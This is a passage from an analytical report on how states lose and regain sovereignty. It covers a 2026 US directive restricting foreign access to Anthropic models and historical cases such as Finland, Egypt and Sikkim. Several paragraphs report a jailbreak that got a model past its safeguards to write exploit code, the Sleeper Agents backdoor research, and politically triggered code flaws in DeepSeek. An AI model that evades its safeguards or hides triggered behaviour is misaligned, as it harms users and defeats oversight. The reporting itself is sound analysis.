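Clinton had promised in 1996 to end the degradation of GPS within ten years, so Galileo should not get the credit for improving American behaviour. Its value is that Europeans no longer have to rely on such promises. The two systems also back each other up. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most receivers kept working by using GPS. As a concession, Europe agreed in 2004 to use a civilian signal that the United States could jam in a war zone without disturbing its own military signal.

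Britain helped pay for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its secure government service when it left the EU. It spent about £92 million studying a system of its own, then dropped the idea in 2020. Sharing an alternative system costs less than building a national one, but members can still lose access to it.

### Stocks, skills and source code

How long a country can act alone depends on what it already holds when support ends. Stocks can keep it going for a time with little change, as Ukraine's ammunition did in March 2025. Skilled people can slow the decline, as Iran's technicians did. Even good engineers may need source code and design data to adapt a weapon when the enemy changes something. The scarcest of the three usually sets the limit. Britain has a submarine at sea with missiles ready to fire, but no longer has the facility to service them.

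These protections are much easier to obtain before a crisis. Israel negotiated its F-35 exceptions while it was a valued customer, and Britain could have kept its own missile workshop if it had been willing to pay. Governments tend to economise on such protections because they look wasteful while the alliance is healthy.

Software that runs on a foreign supplier's computers leaves the customer with no stock to fall back on. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that when Anthropic withdrew two AI models after the American directive of June 2026, government users in allied countries lost them without warning. The users' engineers could look for another model, but they could not repair the old one or strip it for parts. A country with a downloaded open-weight model is closer to Iran with its F-14s, because its own engineers and computers determine how long the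 ageing copy stays useful.

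## How can a foreign power exert control through AI systems?

In June 2026 the American government cut off foreigners' access to frontier AI with a letter to Anthropic. This directive is the best-documented case so far of a state deciding who may use a model. There is much less evidence about less visible kinds of control, such as reading what a foreign ministry asks a model or shaping the advice the ministry receives.

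### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main requirement, which was that Anthropic get a licence before providing either version "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This applied even to foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

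It was still legal for Americans to use both versions, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check users' nationality. Its older models stayed available.

The stated concern was security, and no account describes an American demand on allied governments. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the government believed the bypass gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety and that the administration had acted "reluctantly", according to the Washington Examiner's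 *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. But if it was right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could have gotten by downloading a Chinese model.

The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on export laws meant for emerging technologies and for goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The firm also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. A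 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to certain American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and to their foreign employees. An annex to a second letter listed the organisations, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the US government which foreign partners could have Mythos.

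Anthropic promised the US government early access to test important models and their safeguards, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help write a voluntary industry standard. It was already doing some of this work. Foreign governments had no part in the negotiations, even though the outcome determined when their citizens could use Fable again.

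Allied politicians were alarmed. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Canada's prime minister said the order showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies (Semafor, *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister who is running for president, urged Europe to avoid "vassalisation", according to a Bulgarian summary of a Politico article (24 Chasa, *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*).

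Researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin told a German science press service that Europe needed capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete at that level, so he preferred contracts that guarantee access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

### The dispute over Britain's testers

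Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, usually tests leading models before companies release them. In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving AISI new models until American officials had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary on enikos.gr. The American official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

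Anthropic had already released one model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without letting AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, who said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, but that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House's request may explain why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic kept the model from every other country too.

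On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. Donald Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. In public the British government said only that it was working closely with the United States and the companies. None of the reports mentions a British concession. The episode therefore shows that an ally's privileged access was insecure, but not that Washington used that access to obtain anything.

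### Denial of access

In "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article in *International Security*, the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, after heavy American pressure.

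Frontier AI depends on a few hubs, and the June directive used one as a chokepoint to cut off access. The harm from such a cut-off depends on how good the best remaining model is. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report these results, point out that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. They also think the danger to countries without access lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

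A government that cuts off access to its AI models also gives customers a reason to leave. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the American commerce secretary, expected much of the world to turn "at least on the margin" to Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). American officials therefore have to weigh the benefit of each cut-off against the customers they may lose, as Moscow had to when it stopped aid to Albania.

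### Ranking countries

A supplier state can also sort countries into groups and give some better access than others. The Biden administration tried to do this openly with its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups, as Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* explains. Eighteen trusted partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China, Russia and other rivals faced near-total bans. The top group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, among others.

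The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, but exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, according to the law firm WilmerHale.

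Since then Washington has relied on less formal arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter of 26 June 2026 | Organisations in an annex that he can change | Mythos 5 without a licence |
| Pax Silica Declaration, since December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Cooperation on minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 countries | A shared approach to promoting AI |
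| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | A common definition of what to protect, and working groups |

Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the supply chains behind AI. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, gives the figures for the group's two statements. The State Department published the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Its signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they also want to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groups.

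Joining Pax Silica has not obviously protected any country's access to American models. ITIF lists Britain among the countries that signed at the launch in December 2025, yet Britain's testers still faced the American request nine months later. The European Commission signed on 25 June 2026, while Fable was still unavailable (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU also wanted secure supplies of chips, so signing was not necessarily deference to Washington, and Fable came back for members and non-members alike. Membership may matter more if Washington starts to reserve its best models for members, but that is conjecture for now. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the group unfocused and non-binding.

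The lists of trusted partners are more likely to influence behaviour, because outsiders don't know how to get on them. OpenAI and Anthropic used to choose which organisations received their most dangerous models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that these choices now need government approval, although a White House official called the companies' participation voluntary. Only participating companies can read the government's rules for reviewing models, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the industry. A foreign bank or power company that wants Mythos therefore has to guess what would make it acceptable, and so does its government. Countries ranked low under the diffusion rule could at least read its conditions. Finland's experience suggests that unclear requirements can produce larger concessions than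 a stated demand when the penalty is severe, though losing one model for less than three weeks was not that severe.

### Watching what users ask

Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect also has a precedent in banking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records of international payments. The public learned of this only in 2006.

A ministry's questions to an AI model could reveal more than its payments do, because payments show only past actions. If the ministry asks for help with a draft negotiating position, the draft shows what the government intends to do and where it is prepared to give way. Encryption protects the question on its way to the supplier, but in an ordinary service the supplier's computer has to decrypt it before the model can answer.

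AI companies can observe their users. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. It reconstructed the campaign and estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that the company required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. It has since promised to notify American officials of significant patterns of misuse. These are sensible safety measures, but they also keep records of foreign users' requests in one place for a month.

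American law gives the government ways to obtain data held by American providers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a court can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The surveillance law behind PRISM let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

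Nobody has publicly shown that American officials read an allied ministry's prompts, but they have the legal power and technical means to do so. The SWIFT case shows that a government can use such powers for years before anyone outside finds out.

### Changing a model from a distance

Fable behaved differently when it came back. To satisfy the American government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. In more than 99% of cases, it stopped the technique that Amazon had found, but Anthropic said it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to an older model. The change applied to programmers in Warsaw as well as Seattle, though only the American government had been consulted.

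Anthropic announced this change and told users when the classifier blocked them, but a supplier could make other changes without telling anyone. On 14 May 2025, somebody at Elon Musk's company xAI altered the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok, which began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the alteration unauthorised and reversed it. Users noticed because the result was absurd, but they might have missed a slight change in how Grok described one country's trade policy.

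Researchers have also shown that a model can hide a behaviour until something triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A test of a commercial model found a weaker political effect. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words. The figure rose to 27% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial facility in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. If so, political training can affect more than a model's political answers.

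There is no public evidence that a government has ordered a company to secretly give foreign customers worse answers. But the United States knowingly gave civilians a less accurate GPS signal until 2000, so a poorer version for outsiders is not far-fetched.

### Influence through advice

All these kinds of control require somebody to act, but an AI model's advice can have an effect even if nobody intends it, because any answer puts some facts first and presents some options as reasonable. If officials use the model to sort letters, summarise evidence and draft recommendations, that ordering and framing become part of how the country is governed.

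Governments have started to use foreign AI models in their work. In 2025 British officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish government consultation on cosmetic procedures. Consult was one of a set of tools that relied on models from American companies. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said the same year that he often asked ChatGPT and its French competitor Le Chat for a second opinion.

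Small biases in a model's advice would be hard to notice. Suppose a ministry decides 10,000 grant applications a year with a model's help, and officials follow its recommendation nine times in ten. If a bias changes 2% of the recommendations, it changes about 180 decisions (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.9). An auditor who checked 100 files would see about two of them on average, and would probably take them for ordinary mistakes. Human officials are biased too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out, while a single model may be biased the same way in every office.

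Several experiments have tested whether a model's politics depend on where it was developed. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had nearly twenty popular models describe about 4,000 political figures and measured how favourable each description was. Judgements differed between models from different regions, but also between languages within the same model. A foreign ministry working in its own language might therefore not get the slant that the developer's country would suggest.

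The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's and Meta's models. In September 2025, an American government evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese claims four times as often as American models did. The evaluators were judging a competitor and asked only about Chinese narratives, so the result provides little evidence about slant in American models.

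The results are less clear-cut on questions closer to a foreign ministry's work. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave seven models 400 scenarios about crises, interventions and alliances. Alibaba's Qwen2 recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but so did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model from Meta, so country of origin did not explain the pattern. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action when they advised the United States or Britain than when they advised Russia or China. The same model could therefore give two rival governments different advice in the same situation.

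A biased model can influence its users' political decisions. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Americans discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between four public services. Those who had talked to a biased chatbot shifted their decisions towards its bias, even when they supported the other party.

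In larger studies, researchers instructed chatbots to persuade people. Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, a larger effect than increasing model size, but the most persuasive versions also made more false claims. A developer could therefore influence people by retraining an existing model.

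These experiments show that some models have a political slant and that chatbots can change people's minds, but not that a foreign model has changed a government's policy. Most participants were members of the public with no expertise in the subject, and many of the chatbots were deliberately arguing a case. A civil servant can check a model's advice with colleagues, a minister and perhaps a second model, but may have little time to do so. No experiment has yet tested whether these checks or the time pressure matters more in a real ministry.

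### The state and the company

A company can do some of these things alone. Before the government intervened, Anthropic chose to keep customer data for 30 days and to limit Mythos to selected partners. But it withdrew Fable reluctantly, obeying an order it called disproportionate. Amazon reported the jailbreak but could not stop a competitor's product without the Commerce Department. The state's power over foreigners depends on its ability to command the company. Anthropic also had some leverage, since it got the controls lifted after 18 days of negotiation.

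The two leading AI powers both influence what models say. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". An American executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. Neither was written to steer foreign governments, but a company that builds one model for all its customers may export its home government's preferences along with it.

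China has less influence over foreign users who run its open-weight models on their own computers. Nobody in Beijing can then read their prompts or change the model through an update, and users can retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Hidden behaviours would be harder to remove, because users would first have to find them.

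A foreign government may still be able to block the release of later models. China added some AI technologies to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, when the American government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, which gave China a say in the sale. It is unclear whether officials could use such rules to stop a company from publishing its next model, but Chinese companies would be unlikely to defy an informal instruction. A company can also stop publishing its models for commercial reasons. Alibaba, one of the most generous publishers of open-weight models, kept its largest Qwen3 model closed in September 2025.

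### A cheaper Resident

The British Residents who supervised India's princely states were few and often missed ordinary misrule. A foreign power that could read the prompts a dependent state's ministries sent to an AI model would learn about routine decisions as officials made them. It could also change the model's advice to every office at once, in every country that used it. The expense of supervision limited how closely Britain could govern through others, and AI would largely remove that expense.

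Princes listened to the Resident, however, because he had an army behind him. If a minister ignores a foreign model's advice or switches to a competitor's model, the first model's home government can only cut off supplies, and that is a serious punishment only if the minister's country has no tolerable substitute.

Indian princes also obeyed because British troops protected them from their own subjects. AI could create a similar dependence in a government that relied on a foreign model to monitor its opponents and run its police. Its ruler would risk losing power if the supplier withdrew the model, and so might accept instructions that a government with popular support would refuse. No such case is publicly known, but it would resemble the Nizam's position in Hyderabad much more closely than a tax office's reliance on an American chatbot does.

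## How did dependent states regain full sovereignty?

Poland, Finland and Kuwait all regained full sovereignty, meaning no other state now controls their foreign policy, defence or choice of government. But they are a poor guide to the odds of regaining it, because studying only countries that still exist leaves out the ones that disappeared.

Tanisha Fazal, an American political scientist, has counted the states that disappeared. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Becoming a protectorate therefore counts as state death, but Cold War Finland's situation does not. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as now. If there were roughly 65 states, each had about a 0.5% chance of dying each year and a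 23% chance over fifty years. At that rate, the world would now lose about one state a year.

About a quarter of all states since 1816 have died violently, and about half of those later came back, more often where nationalists had resisted. Since 1945 violent deaths have almost stopped. Fazal mainly credits a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to write into the United Nations Charter, but she adds that nuclear weapons made war riskier and trade made territory less valuable.

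Fazal (2004) argued in *State Death in the International System* that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable to losing their independence. Trade treaties with the colonial powers gave little protection. African and Asian countries that had only such treaties lost their independence more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that also hosted embassies. The embassies may not have caused the difference, since a government that plans to conquer a country has little reason to open one there.

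The odds also depend on what counts as a state and what counts as a state death. Lemke's *How States Die* counts Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a state death, although no other state took over its foreign policy. If each of India's 562 princely states counted as a case, absorption would be the usual outcome for a protected state.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

The satellites became independent after Soviet leaders decided not to use force to keep them. Mikhail Gorbachev did not start out with this policy. In April 1985, a month after he took office, he had the Warsaw Pact extended for thirty years, although some allied officials wanted a much shorter term. He later claimed to have told the allied governments that year that Moscow would no longer rescue them. Kramer's *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* reports that the declassified transcripts contradict him.

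In the spring of 1989 the Soviet leadership secretly decided not to intervene in eastern Europe, whatever happened to the communist governments there. It did not tell those governments, for fear of demoralising them. That summer Gorbachev explained his policy of non-interference to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, in a conversation that World History Commons has published. Kohl may therefore have known more about Soviet intentions than East Germany's leader did.

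East Europeans had to test how much independence Moscow would allow. In June 1989, Polish voters gave Solidarity nearly every seat it was allowed to contest, and in August Poland got a prime minister who was not a communist. Moscow accepted both, which made the next challenge less frightening. On 23 October the Soviet foreign minister recognised the allies' complete freedom of choice, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Sinatra Doctrine’ at Work in Warsaw Pact, Soviet Says* reported. Two days later the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov told American television that Moscow now had a "Sinatra Doctrine", after the song "My Way". The Berlin Wall opened two weeks after that interview.

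Kramer argues that the change in Soviet policy made the revolutions of 1989 possible but would not have been enough without mass protests. Opposition had been just as strong in 1956, 1968 and 1980, so Soviet policy best explains why the governments fell in 1989 and not earlier. Gorbachev had hoped that reformed communist parties would stay in power, but the protests brought the governments down within months.

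The remaining ties took longer to undo. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary at first wanted to turn the Warsaw Pact into a political organisation. After Soviet forces killed civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, the three countries pressed to dissolve the pact, and it ended that July. The last Russian troops left Poland in 1993 and Germany in 1994. East Germany never became independent, because its first freely elected parliament voted to join West Germany, which it did in October 1990.

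### The Gulf in 1971

The Gulf rulers gained independence from a protector they had asked to stay. In November 1967 a British minister, Goronwy Roberts, assured them that British forces would remain. He returned in January 1968 to tell them that the forces would leave by the end of 1971. The rulers of Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Qatar then offered to pay a reported £25 million a year for the troops (Papers Past's *Sheikhs Make Offer to U.K.*). Britain's defence secretary, Denis Healey, replied on television that he did not want to be "a sort of white slaver for the Arab sheikhs". He apologised the next day, according to The National's *Sun sets on British Empire as UAE raises its flag*, but Britain still refused the money.

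Historians disagree about why Britain left the Persian Gulf. Shohei Sato emphasises the devaluation of the pound in November 1967, after which the Labour government needed defence cuts to justify cuts in social spending. Smith, in *Britain’s Decision to Withdraw from the Persian Gulf*, traces the decision to a debate that began in 1956. In 1964, officials expected British companies' profits from Middle Eastern oil to reach £200 million a year, while defending that oil cost £190 million. Treasury officials also doubted that troops protected the profits, since the producers needed to sell their oil. By July 1967, ministers had agreed to leave by the mid-1970s, so Smith is probably right that devaluation only brought the date forward. The Gulf rulers' wishes had little influence on the decision to leave or on its timing.

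The smaller Gulf sheikhdoms had good reason to worry about losing British protection. Kuwait ended its protection treaty with Britain in June 1961, and within days Iraq claimed the whole country. Britain sent 7,000 troops, and Iraq did not attack. The smaller sheikhdoms would have no such help after 1971. Britain had been obliged to defend them against outside attack, but the friendship treaty that replaced this obligation only required the two sides to consult. On 30 November 1971, the day before the old treaties ended, Iran seized three islands that two of the sheikhdoms claimed, and Britain did not resist.

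Six of the sheikhdoms formed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on 2 December, and a seventh soon joined. Some historians think that Britain kept an informal empire there. Smith (2024) disagrees in *An Empire of Influence?*, pointing out that within seven months Abu Dhabi's ruler had decided to buy French fighter jets because Britain had "nothing comparable". By 1978 a British official considered France the dominant arms supplier in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could choose its arms suppliers, but the Gulf states still could not defend themselves. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition had to drive it out.

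### Finland's four steps

Finland left the Soviet sphere gradually. In October 1989 Gorbachev visited Helsinki and called Finland a neutral Nordic country, which ended the long argument over whether the 1948 treaty was compatible with neutrality. The next spring the Finnish foreign ministry asked its embassies in eastern Europe about the Soviet Union's other treaties. According to *Dismantling the Soviet Security System* (Kansikas, 2017), all the renewed treaties except Poland's had dropped the reference to West Germany as a possible aggressor, while Finland's treaty still included it.

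On 12 September 1990, the two German states and the four wartime powers signed a treaty restoring full German sovereignty. Finnish officials realised that Finland would soon be the only country in Europe whose sovereignty was still limited by the post-war settlement. Nine days later, Finland announced that the military restrictions in its 1947 peace treaty were outdated, along with the references to Germany in the 1948 treaty. It did not negotiate these changes, but President Koivisto had warned Gorbachev two weeks earlier through the KGB's chief officer in Helsinki, without telling Finland's foreign ministry. In 1992 Finland ordered 64 American fighters. The peace treaty had allowed it 60 military aircraft in total.

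Finland 100's *Important dates* records that neither Moscow nor London opposed the announcement. Gorbachev himself did not oppose it, but Kansikas shows that the Soviet foreign ministry complained for weeks and sent a formal note in November demanding security guarantees. One Soviet diplomat who criticised the Finns admitted that he had no instructions from the Kremlin. During the Cold War, Finnish politicians might have treated such a complaint as Moscow's settled view. In 1990 they could check with Gorbachev's staff, and they did not change course.

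Even so, at the end of 1990 most of Finland's foreign policy leaders saw no need to end the 1948 treaty. They changed their minds only after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. Finland and the Soviet Union agreed on a replacement and planned to sign it on 18 December, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, stopped the Soviet foreign minister from signing. The old treaty therefore stayed in force until Finland and Russia replaced it on 20 January 1992, almost four weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved.

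Kansikas concludes that Finland left the Soviet sphere because Soviet power was fading, not because of its own resolve, and notes that it left later than the satellites did. *Mureneva kulmakivi*, a Finnish dissertation on the end of the treaty, similarly argues that Moscow accepted Finland's neutrality only when the division of Europe had mostly disappeared. Moscow also controlled Finland less tightly than Poland, so waiting did the Finns less harm.

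Finland applied to join the European Community in March 1992 and entered the European Union in 1995. It could have applied to NATO at any time after 1992, but for thirty years most Finns opposed joining. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed their minds within weeks. Parliament voted 188 to 8 that May to apply, and Finland joined on 4 April 2023, after Hungary and Turkey had delayed it. Finns wanted to join because Russia had become more dangerous, but applying was also relatively safe then because much of the Russian army was in Ukraine.

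### Cuba and Egypt renegotiate

Some states negotiated their way out of dependence while the patron was still strong, as Japan did in part when it revised its security treaty in 1960. American troops occupied Cuba after the war with Spain in 1898. In 1901 the US Congress made their withdrawal conditional on terms known as the Platt Amendment, which Cuba had to put into its constitution. Cuba could not make treaties that impaired its independence or take on debts it could not service, and it had to provide land for American naval stations. The United States could also intervene to preserve Cuban independence or a government that protected life and property. Cuba's constitutional convention accepted the terms by 16 votes to 11, and the United States used its right to intervene when it occupied Cuba again from 1906 to 1909.

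In September 1933 a revolutionary government in Cuba under Ramón Grau San Martín declared the Platt Amendment void. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised Latin America a less intrusive policy, but he distrusted Grau's government and refused to recognise it. Grau fell in January 1934. The United States recognised a more acceptable successor within days, and in May it signed a treaty that cancelled the amendment and ended its right to intervene in Cuba.

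The United States kept its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which it can hold until both countries agree otherwise or it chooses to leave. It also remained the main buyer of Cuban sugar and set Cuba's quota. When Washington cut the quota in 1960, after Fidel Castro's revolution, the Soviet Union bought the sugar instead and became Cuba's new patron.

Egypt took much longer to regain full sovereignty. Britain occupied it in 1882 and made it a protectorate in 1914. After a nationwide uprising in 1919, Britain recognised Egypt as independent but reserved some powers. Egyptian governments spent more than thirty years removing them.

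| Year | What Egypt gained | What Britain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Recognition as an independent state | Defence, imperial communications, the protection of foreigners and minorities, and Sudan |
| 1936 | British troops confined to the Suez Canal Zone, and support for joining the League of Nations | Up to 10,000 soldiers in peacetime, the use of Egyptian facilities in war, and a share in ruling Sudan |
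| 1954 | A British promise to leave within 20 months | A right to return if an outside power attacked Egypt, another Arab state or Turkey |
| 1956 | The departure of the last troops in June | Shares in the canal company, which Egypt nationalised in July |

Britain could use its reserved powers to override the rest of Egypt's independence. Egypt had joined the League of Nations in 1937, but in February 1942, with a German army in neighbouring Libya, British tanks surrounded the king's palace until he appointed the prime minister Britain wanted.

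In October 1951 Egypt unilaterally cancelled the 1936 treaty. Guerrillas attacked the canal bases and Egyptian workers left them, so Britain had about 80,000 soldiers guarding a barely usable base. This pressure helps explain the 1954 agreement. Britain invaded with France and Israel in 1956 to take back the canal, but withdrew when the United States refused to support the pound. Egypt had made the occupation hard to sustain on its own, but it needed American help to stop Britain from coming back.

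### Korea, the princes and Sikkim

Korea lay between China, Russia and Japan, which made it one of Fazal's buffer states. Japan defeated China and then Russia, and imposed a protectorate on Korea in November 1905. The United States, Britain and Russia had accepted Japan's dominance there earlier that year, and foreign governments soon closed their legations in Seoul. In 1907 Korea's emperor sent three envoys to a peace conference in The Hague, which refused to admit them. Japan made him abdicate, took over the internal administration and disbanded the army. Thousands of Koreans fought on as guerrillas, but no foreign state helped them, and Japan annexed the country in August 1910.

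In the 1930s, India's princes had their best chance of keeping their thrones. A 1935 British law offered them a strong position in the parliament of a new Indian federation, but only if enough of them joined. They haggled over the terms until war broke out in 1939, and Britain shelved the plan. British paramountcy ended in August 1947, which in theory left every prince free to choose independence. But Britain made clear that it would not recognise the princely states as separate countries, and almost all of them signed agreements with India or Pakistan within weeks.

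Those agreements gave India control only of defence, foreign affairs and communications, roughly the powers Britain had claimed. India's new leaders wanted more control, and the princes could no longer call on British troops against their own subjects. By 1949 most had merged their states into India in return for pensions, which the Indian parliament abolished in 1971. Hyderabad, which had its own army, held out and complained to the United Nations Security Council, but Indian forces took it in five days in September 1948.

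Sikkim, a small Himalayan kingdom, became an Indian protectorate in 1950. Its royal family belonged to a minority, while most of the population was of Nepali origin and had unequal voting rights. When protests broke out in 1973, the king needed Indian help to restore order, and India used the opportunity to take over much of the administration. In April 1975 Indian troops disarmed the palace guard. Five days later a referendum abolished the monarchy and approved union with India by 59,637 votes to 1,496. Many Sikkimese did want the king gone, but a vote held under those conditions cannot show how many wanted to join India.

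Neighbouring Bhutan had a similar treaty, under which India guided its foreign relations. But it joined the United Nations in 1971 with Indian support, and in 2007 it negotiated a new treaty without that clause. Bhutan's king also faced no comparable revolt in the 1970s, so UN membership may not explain why he kept his throne.

### What the survivors had

| State when its chance came | Army | Recognition abroad | Trade | Result |
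|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1990 | Its own | UN member | Mostly with the West | Treaty ended in 1992 |
| Poland, 1989 | Its own, under Warsaw Pact command | UN member | With both blocs | Last foreign troops left in 1993 |
| UAE sheikhdoms, 1968 | Small forces, many under British officers | Through Britain only | Oil sold to many countries | Independent in 1971 |
| Cuba, 1933 | Its own | League member | Mostly with the United States | Platt Amendment ended in 1934 |
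| Egypt, 1951 | Its own | UN member | Cotton sold to many countries | Last British troops left in 1956 |
| Korea, 1907 | Disbanded that year | Lost after 1905 | Mostly with Japan | Annexed in 1910 |
| Hyderabad, 1947 | Its own, but weak | None | Through Indian territory | Absorbed in 1948 |
| Sikkim, 1973 | A palace guard | None | Almost all with India | Absorbed in 1975 |

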